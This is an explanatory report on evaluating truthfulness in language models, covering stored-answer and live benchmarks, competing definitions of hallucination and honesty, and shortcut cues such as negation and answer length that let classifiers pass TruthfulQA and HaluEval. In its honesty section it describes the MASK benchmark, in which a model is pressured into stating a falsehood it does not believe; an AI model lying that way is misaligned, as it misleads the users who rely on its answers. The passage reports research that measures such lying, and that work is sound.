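# Static versus live evaluation of truthfulness in language models

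## What is held fixed in a test of truthfulness?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when they have the facts wrong. A test of truthfulness measures how far a model avoids asserting false things, and researchers build such tests in two ways. They can collect and label true and false answers in advance and see whether a model or some other program tells them apart, or they can put questions to a model and check its answers. The resulting scores often go by the same names, but a high score on stored answers is evidence that a system recognises falsehoods, and a high score on live questions is evidence that a model seldom produces them, so a system could do well on one test and badly on the other.

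### The parts of a test item

An item, the smallest unit of such a test, has four parts: a question, an answer, a reference answer that the test-makers treat as correct, and a judge, the person or program that decides whether the answer is right. For example, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides true and false reference answers for each question, with a source that supports them, and either people or a specially trained model judge the replies.

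*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual benchmark as a triple (X, Y, S), where X is a set of prompts, Y the expected outputs, and S a scoring function that compares a model's outputs with Y. The triple doesn't include the model's answers, because the model produces them when the test runs. A stored-answer benchmark adds a set A of ready-made answers, and Y becomes a true-or-false label for each one. Instead of answering the prompts, the system under test judges the stored answers, which is the judge's job in a live test, and S checks its verdicts against the labels.

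Test-makers can freeze or renew each of the four parts largely independently. They can reuse a question for years or write a new one each time, and they can store a model's answer or request a new one. The judge may be a fixed matching rule, or a language model that its developer later withdraws. The reference answer can also be frozen or updated, but it is easy to overlook that a frozen one may go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 question set that still lists China as the most populated country in the world, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

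### One question in four designs

Four combinations cover most of the tests in use.

| Design | Question | Answer | Reference answer | System under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-answer benchmark | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, as a label on each answer | A model or detector that judges answers |
| Fixed-question live evaluation | Fixed | New | Usually fixed | A model that writes answers |
| Fresh-question live evaluation | New each round | New | New each round | A model that writes answers |
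| Product audit | Fixed or new | New | Needs updating as facts change | A chatbot service, with its search tools and hidden settings |

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "When was the latest Summer Olympics?" to clarify the field's terminology. In late 2026, the right answer is 2024, in Paris.

A stored-answer benchmark might contain a question about the Olympics with two answers, "In Paris, in 2024" labelled true and "In Tokyo, in 2021" labelled false. The system under test could be a language model told to pick the true answer, or a detector, which is a method that flags false or unsupported text using either the words alone or signals inside the model that wrote them. The tester records which answer the model picks, or how strongly the detector flags each answer. The record does not show what the model would have written if asked the question directly. A good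 score over many such items means that the system can separate the stored true answers from the stored false ones.

Much then depends on where the false answers came from. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) separates benchmarks built by telling a model to write plausible falsehoods, as HaluEval was with ChatGPT, from benchmarks that collect models' errors on ordinary questions. "Tokyo, 2021" is the sort of mistake that a model with old training data makes without being told to. Detecting it is a different task from detecting an answer like "Cairo, 2023", which a model might produce when told to invent a falsehood.

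In a fixed-question live evaluation, the tester sends the question alone and records the full reply, the model's version and settings, and the judge's verdict. If the model writes that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021, the judge compares this with the reference answer and marks it false. If the model writes that it does not know, it has asserted nothing false, so the test-makers need a rule for scoring that reply. A good score means the model made few false statements on this list of questions, under this prompt. The tester can send the same list to next year's model, but the comparison is valid only if the list has stayed out of the newer model's training data and the reference answers are still correct. The Olympics answer will be out of date in the summer of 2028.

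Fresh-question evaluation replaces the list of questions at every round. A person or, more often, a program writes new items from a trusted source such as Wikipedia, so one round might include the original question and the next might ask which city hosted the Games after Tokyo. The tester has to keep the new question, the passage behind its reference answer and the model's reply so that the verdict can be checked later. A good score is evidence about how a model answers a kind of question, and the model cannot earn it by memorising a published list. However, scores from different rounds are harder to compare. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) treat the old and new lists as two samples from the same domain, and point out that a disagreement between the two rankings does not by itself reveal the cause. The models may behave differently on unfamiliar items, or the new items may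 measure something slightly different.

For a product audit, the tester types the question into the public chatbot, perhaps once a month. The service may search the web before it replies, and the company may change the underlying model or its hidden instructions between tests. The tester therefore needs to record the date, the full reply, any links in it and, where the service shows this, whether it searched the web. If the reply is "Paris" and the model's training data end in 2023, the answer probably came from the search tool. A good score means that people who used the service in that period got true answers to questions like these, but it doesn't measure how well the model would have done on its own.

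### Two meanings of "static"

Researchers use "static" in two senses. Sometimes it describes stored text that the system under test reads and assesses. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), which concerns defences against scams, a model receives the complete transcript of a conversation in the static condition and responds turn by turn in the live condition. More often, "static" describes a fixed list of questions. Deniz and colleagues use it for prompts that testers reuse across generations of models, and "dynamic" for newly generated prompts. The model writes new answers to both kinds of prompt. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced a platform where the public compares chatbots, likewise contrasts static benchmarks with live ones that include fresh questions.

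A variant of the second usage is about the facts rather than the questions. Jiang and colleagues call a benchmark static when its factual content stays the same while the world changes. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to tests that define truth by fixed documents or facts.

This report mainly distinguishes stored answers from new ones. A test with a fixed list of questions therefore counts as live whenever the model writes its own answers, although much of the literature on leaked test data would call it static. The list alone doesn't determine whether a test is static or live. In TruthfulQA, for example, Lin and colleagues use the same questions both for free answers and for a multiple-choice task built from the stored reference answers.

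The term "live" can also mislead. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, distinguishes collections that place a correct and a false answer together in the prompt from "live-generation" collections, in which a model responded freely and someone labelled the response afterwards. This difference greatly affects how natural the errors are, but a detector that reads the live-generation responses later is still working on stored answers. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction without the word "live", sorting benchmarks by whether models generate hallucinations or discriminate them.

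### Truthfulness, factuality, hallucination and honesty

These four words name different relations, and a single reply about the Olympics can satisfy some of them and fail others.

Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. They count claims that hold only within a belief system, such as astrology, as false. A model that replies "No comment" to everything is therefore perfectly truthful. They accept this consequence and score informativeness separately, much as search engines are measured separately on the accuracy and coverage of their results.

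Factuality is agreement between an answer and the facts of the world, as established by an outside source. It overlaps with truthfulness, but a model earns no credit for declining to answer. A model that says it does not know when the last Olympics took place avoids stating a falsehood but supplies no fact. Bang and colleagues similarly point out that teaching a model to abstain does not improve its knowledge.

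Hallucination is the most contested of the four. The word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, and then spread to summaries containing claims that the original document did not support, even if those claims were true. Bang and colleagues stay close to that origin by defining a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to. They call it "intrinsic" if it conflicts with the input and "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the training data. Their Olympics examples show how this differs from factual error. In one, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo. The answer is out of date, so it fails on factuality, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In another, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and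 asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model's answer, "Paris", is where the Games were actually held, but it is a hallucination because it conflicts with the document.

They draw the distinction mainly because the two problems call for different remedies. Access to current documents can fix an outdated answer, whereas a model that describes a nonexistent bookshop (another of their examples) needs to detect the limits of its knowledge. The definition is hard to apply from outside because many developers keep their training data private, as Chen and colleagues note, so a tester usually has to assume what a model has read. A user who believes the answer "Tokyo" is equally misinformed under any definition.

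Other authors use "hallucination" in a wider sense. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes conflict with verifiable real-world facts under "factuality hallucination", an extension that Bang and colleagues oppose. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) notes that the field has no settled definition and offers a broader one, which covers any statement, made without qualifying language, that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues add that their mathematical results also cover the definition based on training data, because they assume error-free training data, which cannot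 support a false statement. For false answers, then, the two definitions differ only where the training data are wrong or out of date, as in the Olympics question.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to turn the dispute into choices that each test-maker must declare. These are a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes priority when sources disagree). An output is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those choices. In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model responds that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination, but one who works on general question answering would not. For open questions without a source document, Liu and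 colleagues let real-world facts override the model's memory, so "Tokyo" becomes a hallucination again. Some disagreement remains, because the scheme marks a claim as "unknown" if nobody can check it, while Norman and colleagues would count an unverified claim against the model.

Honesty concerns the match between what a model says and what it appears to believe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, state the relations as rules over all statements S:

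- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness, since the model with the old training data may honestly report Tokyo. Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness as a standard partly because an evaluator can check it against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that rewarding a system both for honesty and for stating a convenient falsehood would encourage it to believe the falsehood.

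Measuring honesty requires some stand-in for belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use consistency. They first give a model a reason to misstate a fact, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a stable answer as its belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie. They separately measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. If a model answers "Paris" whenever the question is neutral but "Tokyo" when a client's press release requires it, "Tokyo" counts as a lie. An ordinary truthfulness test would score it the same as a "Tokyo" based on outdated knowledge, and Ren and colleagues object that developers often present such tests as evidence of honesty.

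### AUROC and Kendall's tau

Some comparisons need a measure other than the percentage of correct answers, such as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The tester does not have to decide how suspect an answer must be to count as false.

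Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. With no ties, it is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and -1 when one ranking reverses the other.

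## How are benchmarks of stored answers built, and can they be passed without knowing the truth?

A stored-answer benchmark needs true and false answers, which its makers can get in three ways. They can write the answers themselves, tell a model to falsify correct ones, or collect what models write during ordinary tasks and have people mark the errors. The choice matters because the system being tested receives only the finished text. If the false answers are, say, longer than the true ones, a system can separate the two by length without using any facts.

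### Answers written by people

TruthfulQA is the best-known benchmark with hand-written answers. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The questions target what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model tends to produce because they are common in its training text. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered that you may develop arthritis. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. The test is therefore harder for GPT-3 than a random set of questions about misconceptions would be.

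The benchmark's main task is a live test, and the stored reference answers only help the judge. Many of these answers paraphrase one another so that the judge can find a match for most of what a model might write. In 2021 the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access.

The stored answers became a test of their own in a second task, multiple choice. Lin and colleagues scored it by probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so it also assigns a probability to any complete answer *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, given the question *q*:

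log p(a | q) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The tester runs each stored answer through the model separately and computes the share of the total probability that falls on the true ones:

score = (sum of p(a | q) over the true answers) / (sum of p(a | q) over all the answers)

Suppose two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones 0.03 and 0.04. The score is the true answers' share of the total, 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3. A stricter variant has a single correct answer for each question and gives credit only if that answer has the highest probability. Under either rule, the model never sees the answers side by side or chooses between them. The score reflects which wordings the model is more likely to produce, so this kind of multiple choice is closer to free answering than the name suggests.

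Many later testers have instead put all the options into one prompt and told the model to pick one. This is simpler, and it works with services that do not reveal probabilities. It also lets the model compare the options, which turned out to be a weakness.

### Answers falsified by a model

Writing thousands of false answers by hand is slow, so for *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write them. They took 30,000 examples from existing collections, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation, and generated a false counterpart to each correct text.

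For question answering, they gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and the right answer, along with an instruction to write an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. The instruction described four ways to go wrong:

- contradict the passage;
- misunderstand the question;
- answer too generally or too specifically;
- draw a conclusion that the passage does not support.

ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one from a single long prompt and one from a conversation that introduced the instruction in stages. To choose between them, Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as an examiner and pick the correct answer from two, and showed it an example with one right and one wrong option. Since both answers in the real pair were false, ChatGPT picked whichever looked more like the truth. In one finished item, the question is which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre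 in 1972 belonged to. The true answer is "Conservative" and the stored false one is "Labour Party".

To use the benchmark, a tester shows a model either the true or the false text at random and asks whether it contains a hallucination. ChatGPT was right on 62.59% of the question-answering items and 58.53% of the summaries, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues suggested that models did badly because the false texts differ from the true ones only in key facts.

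HaluEval's second, smaller part contains 5,000 ordinary requests with ChatGPT's replies. Each reply was checked by three people for false, unverifiable or irrelevant content, which they found in 977 replies (19.5%). Li and colleagues had selected requests to which ChatGPT gave inconsistent replies when asked three times, so this figure does not estimate ChatGPT's usual error rate.

### Errors collected from ordinary tasks

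The third approach collects errors that models make without being told to. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from models that had been given documents to work from, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation. Human annotators marked the unsupported words in each response and classified each error as a conflict with the document or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. The tasks are question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into prose, and six models wrote the responses, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, according to *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025).

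A tester who wants one label per response must derive it from these marks. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked passage. By that rule, 1,706 of the 5,767 question-answering responses (29.6%) count as hallucinated.

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for harder cases. They chose ten models from eight families on a public leaderboard, where dozens of models summarise the same passages, and ran five automatic hallucination detectors over the summaries. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed garbled passages, leaving 660 summaries of 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled these summaries.

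Detectors do poorly on this set. The best, GPT-4-Turbo, reaches a balanced accuracy of 58% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on hallucinated summaries, for which guessing gives 50%). The scores are low partly because the set was built from summaries on which detectors disagreed, so at least one detector was wrong about each. But GPT-4-Turbo had no part in that selection, and neither did three versions of a checker called MiniCheck, which scored between 50% and 55%. Bao and colleagues caution that their results hold only for such difficult summaries.

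In these collections, unlike in TruthfulQA, "false" means unsupported by the supplied document, so a true statement can count as an error. FaithBench labels unsupported content "benign" if readers would accept or welcome it, and uses "questionable" for cases on which people may reasonably disagree.

Some benchmarks also reuse data from others. HaluBench combines 14,900 answers from six sources, and each entry has a passage, a question, an answer and a label of PASS or FAIL. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10,000 of the answers come from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth and 1,000 from each of four other question-answering collections. Any flaws in the HaluEval data therefore carry over to two-thirds of HaluBench.

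### The advantages of storing answers

Stored answers give the makers time to get the labels right. FaithBench's annotators first worked alone, then met to discuss their differences. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for distinguishing fully faithful summaries from clearly bad ones, but only 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category. A judge who must score thousands of new answers after every model release seldom has time for a second round. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues had an outside reader pick the true answer in each of 100 pairs, and the reader disagreed with their label on seven.

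The labelling also has to be done only once. After that, another test requires only enough computing to run the system over the stored text, and a program can compare the system's verdicts with the labels. Another laboratory can repeat the test years later on the same words.

For comparisons, the most useful advantage of stored answers is that every system faces the same material. When two models answer freely, one may make blatant mistakes and the other subtle ones, and a judge may catch more of the blatant ones. With stored answers, a difference between two detectors' scores can't come from a difference in what they read. These advantages depend on the answers staying out of training data and the facts staying the same. TruthfulQA has problems with both, since Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found 47% of its items online, and some of its answers are out of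 date.

### The odd one out

Even when a test's labels are correct, a model may be able to pass it without knowing the truth. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025), a post by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, described a simple decision tree that could in theory score 79.6% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the question. Random guessing would score about 22%.

The tree uses two familiar test-taking rules. The first eliminates any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct. For example, one TruthfulQA question is whether water can be turned into wine, and the options are "no", a plain "yes", a "yes" that credits miracles and a "yes" that credits Jesus. If either of the specific answers were correct, the plain "yes" would be correct too, so the rule eliminates both. The second rule is to look for the odd one out, which here is "no", the correct answer.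 The tree applies both rules and guesses from whichever leaves fewer options.

Picking the odd one out was enough to score 73% on its own. This works because the false options are usually paraphrases of the same misconception, so they resemble each other more than they resemble the true answer. The paraphrases helped a judge assess free answers, but they can reveal the true answer when they are listed together as options. This doesn't happen under the original probability scoring, because the model reads each answer separately.

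The 79.6% figure comes from working through 256 questions by hand and assumes that both rules are applied perfectly. It may also be slightly too high because of a logical flaw in the first rule, which Turner credits Alex Cloud with pointing out. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, applied the rules without seeing the questions, it got two-thirds of them right, still about three times the rate of guessing.

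Lin, Evans and James Chua responded the same month with a binary-choice version. Each question has one true and one false answer, so neither can be the odd one out. They chose the false answers by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to resemble the true answer in format and length. They dropped 27 of the original questions because these had no suitable false answer, which left 790 pairs.

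They also argued that earlier results were probably sound, because a model that exploited the extra options should do better with many options than with two, and nearly all the models they tested did better with two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that guesses also does better with two options (50%) than with the original set (22%). A model could therefore gain a little by picking the odd one out and still score higher on the binary version. Scores on the two versions were closely correlated, however, which suggests that the flaw had not greatly distorted comparisons between models.

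### Passing the binary version

Even when a question has only two options, the true and false answers differ in ways that a program can learn. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the answer pairs, without the questions. It picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs.

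This does not prove that the test can be passed on style alone, because the trained model may have used knowledge as well. An answer to a TruthfulQA question often states a complete claim, and a model can use medical knowledge to reject the claim that coughing stops a heart attack without seeing the question. Similarly, Balepur and colleagues note that a model that sees only the options may rely on a shallow cue, or it may infer the question and answer it. For example, a reader given the options soda can, styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine may guess that the question is about recycling. Balepur and colleagues therefore have models reconstruct the question from the options, and they count an item as flawed only if the models choose the correct option but reconstruct the wrong question.

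Another way to exclude knowledge is to use a classifier that has none. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Tesic and colleagues, 2024) did this for several multiple-choice benchmarks with classifiers that register only which words and word pairs occur in the prompt, and these could often predict the correct option. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, a study from the University of Utah, went further and reduced each TruthfulQA answer to six numbers:

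- whether it opens with a negation;
- how many negations it contains;
- how much it hedges;
- how many words it has;
- how long its words are on average;
- what share of its words are distinct.

Namjoo and colleagues then used a logistic regression, which adds up the six numbers with learned weights, to estimate whether the answer was true. They trained it on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until every pair had been tested. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

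Negation accounts for most of this. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Because the questions are about misconceptions, the right answer is often a denial, such as "nothing happens if you break a mirror". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate in such answers. The cue is arguably part of the topic rather than a mistake in the writing, but a system that favours denials would still do well on this test and would have no advantage on questions where the surprising answer is "yes".

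These experiments show how much of a score could come from something other than knowledge. The risk is greatest for systems trained on the benchmark, because training on labelled pairs rewards any pattern that predicts the label. None of the experiments shows that ordinary language models use the cues when they see the question and the options together, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result.

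### Removing the cues by pruning

Namjoo and colleagues tried to repair the benchmark by deleting the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, gives each pair *i* a score:

bᵢ = sum of |β_f| × |Δz_{i,f}| over those features f for which pair i leans the same way as the whole dataset

Here Δz_{i,f} is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature *f*, in standard deviations, and β_f is the regression's weight for that feature. For instance, true answers tend to have more negations than false ones, and the regression uses this tendency, so a pair scores high if its true answer has many more negations than its false one. A pair that goes against the tendency gets no points for that feature.

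The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the regression, recomputes all the scores and repeats until the AUROC falls to a chosen limit. It then goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUROC back above the limit. Refitting is essential, because the AUROC never fell below 0.583 when Namjoo and colleagues ranked the pairs once and deleted them in that order.

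With a limit of 0.53, 476 of the 790 pairs remain, and the six features separate their answers with an AUROC of 0.528. Namjoo and colleagues ran 14 open models on both versions to check whether the smaller test still ranks models the same way. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.827, compared with an average of 0.910 for random subsets of the same size. Pruning therefore changes the order somewhat more than removing 314 pairs at random typically does, though some random subsets changed it as much.

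Namjoo and colleagues also tested what systems learn from the two versions. They had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer is longer and contains the negation and hedging, while the true one is a bare positive statement. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full benchmark or the pruned one. After training on the full set, the classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% of the reversed pairs right. Guessing would have given 50%, so it had evidently learned to look for the style of a true answer. It got 45.0% after training on the pruned set, compared with an average of 24.2% for random subsets of equal size. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant margin. The choice of training set made no significant difference to any classifier on 131 pairs written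 without regard to style.

Pruning shrinks some categories far more than others, which the AUROC does not measure. Every category keeps at least one pair, but only 6 of the 22 pairs on superstitions remain, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics, compared with 78 of 100 on general misconceptions. The truth about a superstition is usually that nothing happens, so removing the cue also removes much of the topic.

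The repair also covers only the six features, and Namjoo and colleagues point out that a low score on them does not rule out other cues. An earlier repair of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark that models could often pass without seeing the question, shows how this can go wrong. Researchers released a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, on which models shown only the options did worse. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on each version, it reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

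### Answer length in HaluEval

The cues in TruthfulQA are much weaker than those in HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues applied their six features to 13 other benchmarks, and the question-answering part of HaluEval was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.973. Its false answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its true ones.

Volodichev and colleagues found that word count alone separates true from false answers in HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.970. A rule that calls every answer longer than 27 characters false is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.59% for ChatGPT, which read the passage. ChatGPT evidently did not use the difference in length, but a detector trained on HaluEval would almost certainly learn to.

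The false answers are longer because of how the two sets were produced. The true answers come from an existing question-answering dataset and are mostly short names, while the false ones come from ChatGPT, which tends to write sentences. The instruction allowed a false answer to have "about 5 more words" than the right one, which is already a lot when the right answer has two words. The average gap of nearly nine words shows that ChatGPT often exceeded this limit. The filtering step selected for plausibility and did not control for length.

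More generally, whenever one process writes the true answers and another writes the false ones, any habit that distinguishes the two writers also distinguishes the labels. Telling a model to make its factual errors subtle doesn't remove its habits of phrasing. MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with hallucinated versions written by a model, has the same problem, though less obviously. The six features give an AUROC of 0.821, and length explains only part of that score. Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern in general knowledge tests. Without the questions, their classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote additional wrong options and guessing gives 10%.

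Volodichev and colleagues needed HaluBench to test their own detectors, so they first removed the length cue. They discarded HaluEval answers until there were equal numbers of true and false ones at each word count. Since the false answers are nearly all longer than the true ones, only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers remained. On these, length gave an AUROC of exactly 0.500, no better than chance. Compared with the original collection, the remaining true answers are unusually long and the false ones unusually short.

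Other cues remained. Volodichev and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of each answer, without the question or the passage. It used TF–IDF, a standard method that gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the collection. The table shows the AUROC of both simple methods on held-out answers.

| Collection | Number of words | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|
| HaluBench, unfiltered | 0.727 | 0.842 |
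| HaluBench, after length matching | 0.580 | 0.663 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.702 | 0.726 |

In the second row, length still slightly predicts whether an answer is false, because the matching applied only to the HaluEval part of HaluBench. Across all of HaluBench, shorter answers are now slightly more likely to be false.

Filtering answers by length can also change a benchmark's balance of true and false answers by accident. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes an experiment that dropped all HaluBench answers of fewer than three tokens because the detectors being tested needed longer text. This left 9,616 of about 15,000 answers. Because HaluEval's true answers are so short, the filter probably removed far more true answers than false ones.

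### Do natural errors escape the problem?

In RAGTruth, the same models wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers on the same tasks, so the habits of two different writers cannot explain the labels. Length alone still gives an AUROC of 0.702 (last row of the table), well above guessing. This is a much weaker cue than HaluEval's 0.970, but about as strong as the six features on binary TruthfulQA.

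Wrong answers generally seem to be longer than correct ones. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had two open models answer questions from three standard collections and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. Answer length predicted whether an answer was wrong with an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other, which rivalled some elaborate detection methods. They suggest that a model adds explanation to keep a false answer coherent, and that one early mistake leads to more. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, which may have added to the effect because a refusal is often longer than a short factual answer.

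Part of the pattern in RAGTruth may arise because longer responses have more chances to fail, if one unsupported passage is enough to label a whole response as hallucinated. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. A one-sentence response then fails 10% of the time, and a five-sentence response fails 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time. Length can therefore predict the label even if the sentences in longer responses are no worse than those in shorter ones.

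Length is therefore a different problem in RAGTruth than in HaluEval. A detector that learns from RAGTruth to flag long answers has learned something about how these models fail, which might be of some use on their future answers, while the same rule learned from HaluEval reflects how the benchmark was built. In both cases, the score overstates how well the detector compares an answer with its source, and the detector would miss short unsupported answers.

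Natural cues cannot be removed by design, so the practical safeguard is to report how well a text-only method does on the same answers. Volodichev and colleagues did this for detectors that run the document and the answer through a small language model and use its internal signals. On RAGTruth's questions, all of these detectors beat the text-only methods, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88. On the length-matched HaluBench, a detector that used seven easily computed statistics about the model's attention (how it distributes weight over earlier words) scored between 0.627 and 0.660, no better than the 0.663 achieved using only the words of the answer. Detectors that used the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads, scored at least 0.79.

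## How does a live evaluation turn a model's answers into a score?

A live evaluation has no stored labels to rely on, so a person or a program has to judge every new answer. The full procedure has six steps:

1. choose the prompts and the model's settings;
2. sample the answers;
3. split long answers into single claims;
4. find evidence for or against each claim;
5. judge each claim by that evidence;
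6. combine the verdicts into a score.

Short-answer tests can skip the third and fourth steps because each answer is a single claim and the test-makers looked up the evidence when they wrote the question.

### Prompts and settings

A prompt usually contains more than the question. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of training models to write more factual long answers, ends each prompt with a request for as many details and examples as possible. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations, tells the model to cite a source for every factual claim. Either instruction changes how much the model asserts, and so how much it can get wrong.

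Some settings affect the score much more than others. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, made almost no difference in HalluHard. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a hallucination rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. Reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, had a larger but irregular effect. On legal questions, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. A score for "GPT-5.2" therefore means little unless the tester reports the effort setting and whether the model could search the web.

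### Short answers: SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built SimpleQA at OpenAI (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). It contains 4,326 questions with short answers, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

Paid annotators wrote SimpleQA's questions under rules meant to make grading easy. Each question had to have one indisputable answer. An annotator could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of their law firm would both be right. The answer also had to stay the same over time and be available by the end of 2023. The annotators saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A low score on SimpleQA therefore shows that a model struggles with questions selected for difficulty,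 and does not estimate how often the model errs in ordinary use.

A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two disagreed. As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed them by hand and traced 15 to grader errors and 13 to carelessness by the annotator. The other 28 came from problems with the questions, such as reputable sources that contradict each other, which puts the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

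To grade a model, ChatGPT compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk. A reply that advises the user to look it up counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

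They combine two percentages into one score. The first is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the second is the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. The F-score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and did not attempt the remaining 35.0%:

correct given attempted = 28.9 / (28.9 + 36.1) = 44.5%

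F-score = 2 × 28.9 × 44.5 / (28.9 + 44.5) = 35.0%

GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, for an F-score of 38.4%. It ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on F-score despite giving far more false answers, so the F-score measures factuality more than truthfulness. The models' ranking can change depending on how heavily the score penalizes declined questions.

### Repairing SimpleQA

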